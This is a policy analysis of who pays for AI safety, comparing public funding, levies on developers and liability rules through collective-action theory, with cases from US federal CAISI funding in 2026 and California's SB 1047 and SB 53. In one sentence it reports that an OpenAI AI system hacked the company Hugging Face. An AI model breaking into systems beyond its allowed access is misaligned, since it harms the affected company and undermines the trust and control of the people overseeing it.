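# Political support for subsidies, levies and liability rules for AI developers

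## Who pays, who gains and who lobbies

A small number of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Testing these systems for dangerous abilities and studying how they go wrong costs money, and so does the damage when they do. Governments have three main ways of deciding who pays. Public funding, or subsidy, is money, computing power or tax relief that government provides out of general revenue. A levy is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms, whether the law calls it a tax, a fee or an assessment. Developer liability is an AI developer's legal duty to pay for harm that its system causes.

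Public funding includes university research grants and the budget of the federal AI testing center. A levy might be a compute levy (a charge on the computing power used to train or run AI models), a token tax (a charge on each unit of text or data that a commercial model processes) or a data center excise tax (a special tax on data centers, usually on their gross receipts or electricity use). Liability can be strict, which means the developer pays even if it took reasonable care. A legislature can limit liability with a safe harbor, which protects a firm from lawsuits if it meets stated conditions.

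People who work on AI policy often assume that public funding passes more easily than a levy or a liability rule. The usual explanation is that a levy or liability rule puts the cost on a few parties, who each have enough at stake to fight it, while public funding spreads the cost across so many people that hardly anyone notices. This is plausible, but the assumption could be false, or true for a different reason. Whether it holds may also depend on the year, because AI became a much more prominent political issue during 2026.

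### Why small groups organize and large ones do not

The economist Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that self-interest keeps members of large groups from acting together on a common interest. Social scientists had long assumed that groups act on their common interests much as individuals act on their own.

His argument starts from the idea of a collective good, which is something that nobody can feasibly withhold from the rest of a group once one member has it. A lobbying victory is one example, because if Congress drops a tax, everyone who would have paid it gains, including those who didn't lobby. A taxpayer who lobbies spends her own time and money, but she receives only a small share of the gain and hardly changes the odds of winning. If others win without her, she benefits anyway. So she doesn't lobby, and neither does anyone else who reasons as she does, even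 if they all think the tax is a bad idea.

Olson compared the individual member of a large group to a firm in a competitive market. All the firms would gain from a higher price, but no single firm will cut its output to get one. He also considered the objection that loyalty and ideology motivate people when money does not. He replied that national states have patriotism, a common culture and often a shared religion to draw on, yet no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions.

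The problem gets worse as a group grows. Each member gets a smaller fraction of the total gain, any one member or handful of members is less likely to gain enough to pay for the effort alone, and the group costs more to organize. Olson therefore distinguished three types of group. In a "privileged" group, at least one member gains so much that it would pay for the whole effort itself. In an "intermediate" group, no member would do that, but there are few enough members to notice who is shirking, so they can strike a deal. In a "latent" group, no one notices whether any given member helps, and the group doesn't act unless someone supplies a selective incentive, meaning a reward only for those who contribute or a penalty only for those who don't. Examples include a union's compulsory dues and the credit references that a trade association gives its members.

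In Olson's account, business has a lobbying advantage because it is already divided into industries with few firms each, which has little to do with its wealth. He cited a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 of which had fewer than 20 members. He included taxpayers among the "forgotten groups," which share an obvious interest but have no lobby to match it.

### A $100 million program, paid for two ways

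If Congress paid for a $100 million-a-year safety program out of general revenue, the average cost would be about 60 cents per individual income tax return, since the Internal Revenue Service receives a little over 160 million of them annually. The top 1% of filers pay around two-fifths of federal income tax, so their share would be nearer $25 a return. If Congress instead split the bill equally among five AI developers, each would owe $20 million a year.

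Suppose lobbying can cut the program's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That cut is worth 6 cents to the average taxpayer (a tenth of 60 cents) and $2 million to one of the firms.

A 10-point cut is worth $10 million to the taxpayers as a group and $10 million to the five firms as a group, but only the firms are likely to pay for a lobbying campaign. If the campaign costs $1 million, any one firm could fund it alone and get back twice what it spent, which makes the five a privileged group in Olson's sense. If it costs $5 million, no firm will act alone, but all five come out ahead by paying $1 million each, and five companies can easily agree to do that. The taxpayers could fund the same $5 million campaign for 3 cents each and get the same rate of return, but they won't, because no single taxpayer's 3 cents makes any difference.

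Real firms differ in size, which helps the lobby. If one developer owed $60 million of the $100 million, the 10-point cut would be worth $6 million to it, so it would pay for the $5 million campaign alone, and its rivals would benefit for free. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

The arithmetic estimates what influence is worth. Whether lobbying money wins votes is a separate question. The arithmetic also leaves out the program's purpose. A taxpayer who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has far more than 60 cents at stake, but she has the same reason as everyone else to leave the lobbying to others.

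### The firm that sends the check may not bear the tax

The $20 million figure is based on the assumption that each firm absorbs the whole charge. Economists use "tax incidence" to mean who bears a tax after prices and wages adjust, as opposed to who sends the payment. How much a firm absorbs depends on how the levy is designed.

A flat assessment of $20 million does not change the cost of serving one more customer, so it gives the firm no new reason to raise prices, and the owners bear it, at least in the short run. A token tax raises the cost of each sale, and in a textbook competitive market buyers pay a share of it equal to S / (S + D), where a 1% price rise leads sellers to expand supply by S% and buyers to cut purchases by D%. If S is 2 and D is 1, buyers pay two-thirds of the tax.

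That calculation changes when the tax covers only some sellers, because customers can then switch to an untaxed one, which they can't do when the tax covers the whole economy. If customers of the five taxed firms can switch this way, D rises sharply. If D is 8, buyers bear one-fifth of the tax and the firms bear four-fifths. These numbers are invented, and there are too few AI developers for the competitive model to fit closely, but a narrower levy should still be harder to pass on, which gives the taxed firms more to lose.

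A broad tax may face less organized opposition than a narrow one. Olson observed that particular industries win loopholes and tariffs, while business as a whole had failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of social-welfare programs. Business as a whole is what he called a latent group, one so large that each member has little incentive to help pay for lobbying that benefits them all. Even the National Association of Manufacturers, which claims to speak for business at large, drew about half its money from about 5% of its members.

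An old objection is that five firms cast no votes. Russell Long, who chaired the Senate Finance Committee for many years, liked to say that tax reform means "Don't tax you, don't tax me, tax that fellow behind the tree." If voters prefer taxes that fall on someone else, a tax on a few firms should be easy to pass. Olson's theory explains who organizes, but it takes a further argument to explain why a few organized firms should prevail over many voters.

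### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that Olson had described one arrangement among several. In the late 1970s he sent students to study government agencies because he doubted the economists' theory that industries "capture" their regulators, according to Contemporary Thinkers' page on *The Politics of Regulation*, the 1980 book he edited. In its concluding chapter he developed a scheme based on whether benefits and costs are each concentrated or diffuse.

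This yields four types. In client politics, benefits are concentrated and costs are diffuse, so the gainers organize and the payers do not notice. In entrepreneurial politics, a few pay and many gain, so a measure needs a political entrepreneur, such as a senator or campaigner, who can rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster. In interest-group politics, both sides have large stakes and organize against each other. In majoritarian politics, neither side has large stakes, and the result depends on what the broad public and its parties think. A Stanford business school course slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), lists river and harbor works as client politics, closing tax loopholes as entrepreneurial, telecommunications as interest-group and welfare increases as majoritarian.

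The AI instruments fit the scheme like this:

| Measure | Who pays | Who gains | Type of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding for safety | Taxpayers | Laboratories, universities and contractors that receive the money; the public, if the work succeeds | Client, partly majoritarian |
| Levy on AI developers | A few firms | The public | Entrepreneurial |
| Developer liability | A few firms, perhaps many smaller ones | People whom AI systems harm; the lawyers who bring their cases | Entrepreneurial, partly interest-group |
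| Safe harbor | People who can no longer sue | Firms that meet the conditions | Client |

So the common view about public funding assumes that client politics is easier than entrepreneurial politics. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, points out that Wilson classified changes in policy by how they shift costs and benefits. This matters for the cases because repealing an old tax exemption then counts as a new concentrated cost, even if the exemption was passed with little notice as a favor to a client.

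The other refinement, from the teaching text *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, replaces "concentrated" with "effectively organized for politics." Client politics then arises where only the supporters are organized, and entrepreneurial politics where only the opponents are. The distinction is useful here because a diffuse interest can have a professional lobby. For example, donors pay the staff of AI safety groups, and antitax groups have offices in Washington. Where such groups are strong, a levy on AI developers looks more like an ordinary fight between lobbies than like entrepreneurial politics.

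### What else economists have said about pressure groups

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He acknowledged exceptions, such as the heavy special taxes on whiskey and playing cards. A levy on AI developers would also be an exception.

Stigler asked why oil refiners had sought import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. He argued that refiners would have had to share the cash with every newcomer, while a quota kept its value for existing refiners. By the same reasoning, an established AI developer might care more about a licensing rule or a safe harbor whose conditions small rivals cannot meet than about a research grant open to all. If so, the largest firms will not be the main lobby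 for public funding of safety, even though they have little reason to oppose it.

In 1976, Sam Peltzman built Stigler's idea into a model of a politician who wants votes. As *Agency Clientele Relationships* summarizes it, concentrated producers organize more easily than consumers and each have more at stake, so they give the politician more support and get more back. But each further favor to producers loses some consumer votes, and the politician stops when the next favor would lose more than it gains. If the model is right, producers should win weakened levies and partial exemptions more often than they defeat a levy outright.

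In a 1983 article, Gary Becker modeled groups as competing directly, with taxes on some paying for subsidies to others. He argued that, free riding aside, taxes discourage useful activity and so cost the payers more than they raise, and that the payers push back harder as this waste grows. As a rule of thumb, the waste grows with the square of the tax rate, so raising $100 million from a base a hundred times as wide, at one-hundredth of the rate, cuts the total waste to about one-hundredth. An economist with no stake in the outcome could therefore prefer public funding to narrow levies.

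In 1987, Fred McChesney argued that politicians gain by threatening an industry with a burden and then accepting its support in return for dropping the threat. He called this rent extraction. If he was right, the sponsor of a levy bill that dies in committee may have got everything they wanted from it, so failed levy bills do not prove that anyone tried hard to pass them.

### A levy and a lawsuit with the same expected cost

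A levy and a liability rule are alike in that both put the cost on developers. Suppose Congress replaces the $100 million levy with a liability rule that creates a 1% chance each year that some AI developer will lose a $10 billion judgment. The expected cost is again $100 million a year. If the risk is divided equally among the five firms, each faces a 0.2% chance of losing the judgment and an expected cost of $20 million a year.

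A firm may still hate the liability rule more. One reason is plain risk aversion. Economists often model a cautious owner as caring about the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of everything hurts much more than twice as much as losing a quarter. On that assumption, a firm worth W that faces a loss L with probability p would pay up to

W × (1 − (1 − L/W)^p)

each year to be rid of the risk. For a firm worth $11 billion, which the judgment would all but destroy, this comes to about $53 million, against an expected cost of $20 million. For a firm worth $50 billion it is about $22 million. For a firm worth $1 trillion it is $20.1 million, or practically no extra at all.

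Risk aversion is therefore a good explanation of why a mid-sized developer would fight liability, but a poor one for the largest developers, which would have other reasons. The chance of a judgment is disputed. If a firm's lawyers put it at 0.6% a year rather than 0.2%, the expected cost triples to $60 million, and nobody can prove them wrong, whereas a levy's rate is set in the statute. A lawsuit also exposes internal documents and ties up executives for years, whatever the verdict. Finally, liability has no clear limit on whom it could affect. A levy specifies who pays, but a rule about harm from AI systems may worry startups, publishers of free models and investors who would never owe the levy, and any of them might join the opposition.

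Levies and liability rules also draw different supporters. A levy raises revenue, and people who hope to spend that money will speak up for the levy. A liability rule mostly benefits people who do not yet know they will be harmed, though it also benefits trial lawyers, who are organized.

But other considerations could lead developers to prefer liability to a levy. Bankruptcy limits losses, so a firm worth $2 billion cannot lose $10 billion. Its expected cost is 0.2% of $2 billion, or $4 million, which is a fifth of the levy. A small developer comparing expected costs should therefore prefer liability. Executives may also think that a disaster will not happen to their firm, whereas the levy is due next year. And people can already sue AI developers over careless injuries under ordinary tort law, so a new statute adds only the exposure beyond that.

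### When voters are paying attention

The theories of Olson and Stigler work best when the public is paying little attention. The political scientist Culpepper (2011) focuses on that condition in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, quotes his definition of an issue's salience as its "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues." Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Voters had little interest in these rules, and managers largely got their way. He compared them with executive pay, which drew much more public attention. The book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2012), concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

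Culpepper argues that on a technical subject that bores voters, legislators and reporters defer to managers, who know the subject and have lobbyists on hand when the details come up. His explanation does not rest on campaign donations. A politician who challenged the managers would have to learn a difficult field and would win few votes, so Culpepper expects parties to leave such matters alone. Once voters care, politicians have more to gain from a fight, and deferring to managers starts to look weak.

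Culpepper's argument implies that organized groups win when the public pays little attention to an issue, while larger, less organized groups have a chance when attention is high. Olson similarly observed that a small industry is strong on its own narrow questions, where it is usually the only organized force, and weaker on questions that divide the nation. For AI, this implies that any political advantage of public funding should shrink as voters pay more attention. A levy that had no prospects when few voters had heard of data centers might do well once they blame data centers for their electricity bills. However, Culpepper's evidence comes from corporate governance, not taxation, and public attention need not always hurt business. Firms can draw attention to a tax themselves by warning that it will eliminate jobs or give China an advantage.

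### How a bill becomes law in the United States

Each instrument faces its own procedural obstacles. A federal bill normally starts in a House or Senate committee, and most bills get no further. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers with identical wording, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override a veto. A simple majority is enough in the House, but senators can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it, so 41 senators can block most bills.

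Public funding usually takes two laws: an authorization, which permits a program, and an appropriation, which gives it money. Congress is supposed to finish twelve appropriations bills before the fiscal year starts on October 1. It usually misses the date and passes a stopgap that keeps most spending near the previous year's level, which makes it harder to fund a new program than to continue an old one. Appropriations bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, but both parties have a strong reason to pass something because parts of the government shut down if no bill passes. A $10 million item can therefore become law as a small part of a bill worth hundreds of billions.

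Budget reconciliation offers taxes another way around the Senate's 60-vote threshold. It lets tax and spending bills pass by simple majority after limited debate, once both chambers have adopted a budget resolution that calls for such a bill. Under the Byrd rule, senators can strike any provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose effect is merely incidental to its purpose. A levy on AI developers can qualify because it raises revenue, but a liability rule almost certainly cannot, because it moves money between private parties. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, faces the same obstacle if Congress tries to enact it as a plain legal command.

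A party with the presidency and bare majorities in both chambers of Congress could enact a levy on its own, but it would need some of the other party's votes to enact a liability rule. On procedure alone, a levy should therefore be easier to get through Congress than a liability rule, though in some states the reverse is true. California requires a two-thirds vote in each house to raise a state tax, but only a simple majority to pass a budget or, in most cases, to change liability law.

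### Other reasons why funding might pass more easily

Even if public funding turns out to pass more often, at least four causes other than lobbying by the payers would produce much the same record.

Legislators may simply doubt that a measure is a good idea. The law professor Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that statutes aimed at a particular technology tend to lock in early designs and age badly, and that lawmakers lack the knowledge to write them well. He also draws on Olson and Stigler to argue that the largest technology companies will shape any rules meant to restrain them. He prefers to rely on existing general law, including tort suits for harm, so his argument counts against a special AI liability statute but not against making developers pay damages. If such doubts decide the outcome, critics with no money at stake should be prominent among the opponents, and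 fixing a bill's flaws should win votes even if the cost to industry stays the same.

Party ideology could instead explain how legislators vote. Republican legislators tend to oppose new taxes and favor limits on lawsuits in every industry, whether or not anyone lobbies them. If ideology is the cause, levies and liability rules should pass under one party and fail under the other even when the firms and their lobbying stay the same. For the usual explanation to hold, members of the same party would also have to vote differently depending on how much of the industry is in their district or how closely their voters follow the issue.

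The advantage of the status quo is harder to separate out. Most bills fail, whatever is in them. Dickinson cites a tracker that lists over 150 federal AI bills in the 118th Congress (2023–2024), very few of which became law. A levy generally needs a new statute, while funding often needs only an increase to an existing budget line. Comparing the two may therefore mean comparing new laws with old programs. A fairer test would compare new levies with new spending programs, or look at levies already in force. If inertia is the main factor, an existing levy should be about as hard to repeal as a new one is to enact, however much its payers spend on lobbying.

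The size of a measure may also affect its support. Public budgets for AI safety are mostly millions or tens of millions of dollars a year, while some proposed levies would raise billions. A legislature may approve the small sum easily and fight over the large one, regardless of who pays. If so, a $10 million fee on AI developers should pass about as easily as a $10 million grant, and a subsidy worth billions should face serious opposition.

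## US federal funding for AI testing and research

The main federal office for testing advanced AI systems is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Under President Biden it was called the AI Safety Institute, and the leading AI companies agreed to share details of their models with it voluntarily. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 the administration had renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after the president's preferred term for AI. No company or federal agency is legally required to act on its findings.

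Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, 2026. CAISI had received the same sum in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $10 million is about 6 cents per individual income tax return, and such a small, diffuse cost might be expected to make a program easy to pass. In the summer of 2026, CAISI had almost no visible opponents in Congress, but its appropriation had not grown.

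### A $10 million line in a $180 billion package

The fiscal 2026 funding became law in January 2026 in a $180 billion package of three spending bills. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the package also directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI. The law's explanatory statement, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research, with "up to" $10 million of that for CAISI. The law also gave $30 million to the pilot version of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which offers computing power, data and software to researchers and students who couldn't otherwise afford them.

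The House passed the package by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. These votes are weak evidence of support for AI testing, because members could only vote against CAISI by also voting against the budgets of the FBI, NASA and many other agencies, shortly before a shutdown deadline.

CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including the loan. Transformer is an AI policy publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work. The loan is unlikely to become a regular source of money. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that Congress gave the whole fund only $5 million in fiscal 2026 and that the fund's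 managers have prioritized full repayment since May 2025. CAISI may therefore have to repay the loan from later budgets.

### Eleven bills from one draft

The attempt to give CAISI more funding began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would have authorized $100 million for CAISI, established both CAISI and NAIRR permanently in law, and overridden many state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Most Democrats thought the preemption provision too broad, and Transformer judged that this had "all but killed" the draft's chances in that Congress.

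As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes how the sponsors instead divided it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. The Science Committee received the bills on research, testing and education. The Energy and Commerce Committee received the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill containing the duties for developers of the most powerful models.

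The division allows a useful comparison because all the pieces had the same sponsors and came before the same Congress. The Science Committee approved its bills on June 25, three weeks after the draft appeared. The FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing by mid-September. Its sponsors introduced it only on July 23, which explains some of the difference, but the difference is also what one would expect if legislators find it easier to spend a little public money than to put duties on a few companies.

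The Science Committee's bill on CAISI was H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. It would write the center into law, rename it again, and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 through 2032. The committee approved it unanimously and approved the NAIRR bill by 29 to 0, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both are authorization bills, so neither provides any money.

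Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also wanted a higher figure but warned against authorizing it in a way that might "undermine future progress on the bill."

Two people familiar with the discussions told Transformer that a House rule keeps a new bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. By this account, the rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, which doesn't quite fit with Roll Call's report that Obernolte offered one. On either account, the committee considering the bill never voted on $100 million. The unanimous vote is evidence that members would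 accept a $20 million program, but it doesn't show how many would have accepted $100 million.

### Why nobody fought the bills

The simplest reason is that the bills cost nobody very much. At $20 million a year, CAISI would cost about 12 cents per income tax return. AI companies would not have to pay or do anything. Under several of the other bills the committee approved that day, NIST would develop guidelines for making federal data usable in AI training, resources for documenting AI models, and a program for tracking AI flaws, all of them voluntary.

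Many potential opponents favored more funding. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. On July 22, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources." By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's request is slightly surprising given Stigler's theory, which gave the largest firms little reason to lobby for public funding of safety. But one request is much less than a lobbying campaign, and the money had not arrived by November.

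The committee's only disagreements were about other bills. One Republican voted against AI literacy programs in schools, and another voted against a bill that would have NIST improve the measurement of data centers' energy and water use. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had planned to amend the data center bill so that NIST could study the effects on nearby communities. She did not offer the amendment because, she said, the majority had threatened to pull the whole bill if she did. Roll Call reports no company lobbying on the amendment. Company interests may still have played a part, because the day's only open quarrel was over a study that might have given local opponents of data centers evidence to use against the companies that build them.

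### Why the sums stayed small

According to the usual explanation, client politics requires a group that wants the money enough to ask for it every year, so a program's budget may not grow even if nobody objects to it. A testing center has no large group of recipients. Most of a bigger CAISI budget would presumably go to staff, and Kratsios told the committee that such people are hard to recruit because they can earn far more in the private sector. The future employees of a larger CAISI are unlikely to lobby for it, because they don't know they would be hired and already have better-paid options. The public would benefit if testing prevented a disaster, but that benefit is as diffuse as the cost.

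The sums that appear in debates about CAISI are hard to compare, because some are yearly and some are not, and some are only proposals:

| Program | Amount | Period and status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026, enacted |
| CAISI, counting the loan | About $15 million | 2026 |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Each year, 2027–2032; authorization only |
| CAISI under the Great American AI Act draft | $100 million | Each year; proposal |
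| NAIRR pilot | $30 million | Fiscal 2026, enacted |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80–90 million | Each year |
| Manufacturing Extension Partnership | $175 million | Fiscal 2026, enacted |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Agency commitments; no period stated |

The Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which funds a national network of centers that advise small manufacturers, is the most telling comparison because it is also part of NIST. The Trump administration requested nothing for it in fiscal 2027, but House appropriators kept it at $175 million, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. The same House bill cut NIST's own research by $119 million. Congress had gone further in the fiscal 2026 law, which barred NIST from reducing the number of centers and required at least 85% of the money to go directly to them. The centers already have staff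 and customers, and members of Congress know which centers are in their districts.

Local projects make up about $405 million of NIST's fiscal 2026 research account, or 40 times CAISI's allotment, according to budget slides that NIST presented in June 2026. Their benefits are highly concentrated because individual members of Congress request them for particular nonprofit institutions, whose names the members must disclose.

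The administration requested $17 million more for AI work at NIST in fiscal 2027, including an expansion of CAISI, while proposing to cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI had not yet received an increase despite having at least some support from the president, whereas the manufacturing program had kept its funding without his support.

The Genesis Mission, which the president launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research, also seems to fit the pattern. On July 22, 2026, Kratsios announced that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it, MeriTalk reported. Its challenges include chronic disease, the electricity grid, semiconductor materials and the design of nuclear weapons components. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* lists industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories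 as partners, all of which have long experience seeking federal funding. Even if the $5 billion is spread over ten years, the yearly amount is 50 times CAISI's appropriation.

But the $5 billion for Genesis is weak evidence of how legislators treat large AI subsidies, because agencies pledged it without Congress voting on the sum for that purpose. It may not be extra money for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios, at the hearing where he discussed the pledge, also said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Some recipients may be getting their old grants under a new name.

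The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is evidence against the idea that a program will be well funded if its recipients can lobby for it. Universities, which do lobby, would use NAIRR's shared computing power. Representative Jay Obernolte argued in committee that without it, advanced AI research might happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. In 2023 a federal task force recommended $2.6 billion for NAIRR over six years, or more than $400 million a year. It received $30 million in fiscal 2026, three times as much as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) but far less than its supporters had wanted.

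A lack of grant recipients cannot explain why CAISI has so much less money than the British institute. Both are government offices that test AI models, and neither has an obvious large group of grant recipients supporting it. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. An Associated Press report published by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's. The two ratios agree if Transformer counted CAISI's loan and the Associated Press did not, and both then imply a yearly British budget of $80–90 million.

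The British institute does have an ally at the top of government, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In Britain, ministers propose the budget and their majority in the House of Commons normally passes it, so a program that ministers want needs few other supporters. Genesis had a similar advantage because the president could tell agencies to take part. An American program without such backing has to persuade appropriators in both chambers of Congress every year, which is probably where organized recipients are most useful.

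The $10 million may also reflect tight science funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* reports that the administration's fiscal 2027 request would cut the science agencies in the same spending bill by 31.3%. Or Obernolte may have meant it when he said he didn't know the right figure. Neither explanation accounts for the manufacturing centers, which faced the same pressure and kept their whole budget. Of the explanations considered, the absence of recipients fits the American evidence best, though it does not explain the British case.

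### What happened at the center in 2026

While the committee agreed that CAISI deserved more money, the administration took away much of the center's independence. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to that company. In May, the Commerce Department deleted a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June, the month of the unanimous vote, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models.

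Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. As of November 8, the center still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was standing in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which is plausible because the same closeness seems to have done so for Genesis.

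CAISI kept testing models during this period. According to Transformer, it still has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But it had little influence. When the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, CAISI seems to have tested them only days earlier, and its results apparently influenced the decision less than a struggle among the president's advisers did. The safety documents that Anthropic published for those models and OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

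Congress was paying for evaluations, but the executive decided who ran them and whether anyone outside government could read the results, so a bigger appropriation would not have prevented any of this. H.R. 9363 would help a little by giving the center its own statute, which would make it harder to abolish. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more authority and money, but it would not require companies to fix what the testers find. Public funding is weaker than liability in this respect, because people who have been harmed can enforce liability in court whether or not the White House is interested.

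### The bills and the budget after the midterms

None of the Science Committee's bills had reached the House floor by September 17, 2026. "It is a frustratingly slow process," Obernolte said that day. The day before, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. The House has a fast procedure for passing uncontroversial bills with a two-thirds majority, and a bill that passed its committee unanimously is an obvious candidate. Obernolte instead talked of combining bills into one package for a floor vote in December. The popular bills may have been held back to win votes for the harder ones, although the crowded election-year calendar would be enough to explain the delay.

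On November 3, voters gave Democrats majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. That month, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which may give CAISI a more permanent group of supporters. Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's agreement, which made a joint package harder to put together.

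Obernolte still hoped to get the summer's AI legislation through the House before the new Congress began on January 3, 2027, according to a November 24 report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The report gives the center's share as $100 million a year from 2027 through 2029, which is the scale of the original draft and five times what the Science Committee had approved. On December 2, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

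The annual appropriation was moving no faster. Congress had funded the government through December 11 with a stopgap, so CAISI was probably still funded at its $10 million rate. On November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft of the fiscal 2027 bill that covers NIST. According to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026), senators proposed modest increases for the National Science Foundation and NASA's science programs, while House appropriators wanted cuts of 20% and 17%, respectively.

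The Senate committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI. Summaries normally omit items as small as CAISI's funding. January's did too, and the funding appeared in the explanatory statement. The Senate draft was also not close to becoming law. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that, as of November 17, the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when the committee would meet to debate its bills. The Senate will have to agree on a figure for CAISI with the House, and H.R. 9363 will expire on January 3 unless both chambers pass it first.

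## State AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress moved slowly, three states passed laws on frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. Each law puts duties on a handful of companies, which should be hard to do if the usual explanation is right. None gives people harmed by AI a new right to sue, but New York's includes a levy on AI developers.

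### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025). The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom* reports that SB 1047 covered models costing more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune (adapt with further training). Their developers would have had to install safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, against disasters such as a cyberattack or a pandemic.

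SB 1047 would also have exposed developers to lawsuits. If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, the state attorney general could have sought damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The bill also proposed a subsidy in the form of CalCompute, a public cloud computing platform for researchers and startups that can't afford their own.

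SB 53 kept CalCompute and the protections for whistleblowers, but changed most of the rest.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
| Lawsuits over severe harm | Attorney general could seek damages and penalties tied to training cost | No new liability for harm; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
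| Yearly outside audit | Yes | In an earlier draft, then dropped |
| New oversight board | Yes | No |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes, starting with a consortium to design it |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |
| Governor | Vetoed | Signed |

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 to 1 in May 2024, according to California Compute, a website about the bill. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 in August, and the Senate accepted the amendments by 30 to 9. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records that the Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 to 8. Wiener therefore gained no Senate votes by removing liability. The governor, not the legislature, blocked SB 1047, though some senators may have voted for it because they expected him to stop it.

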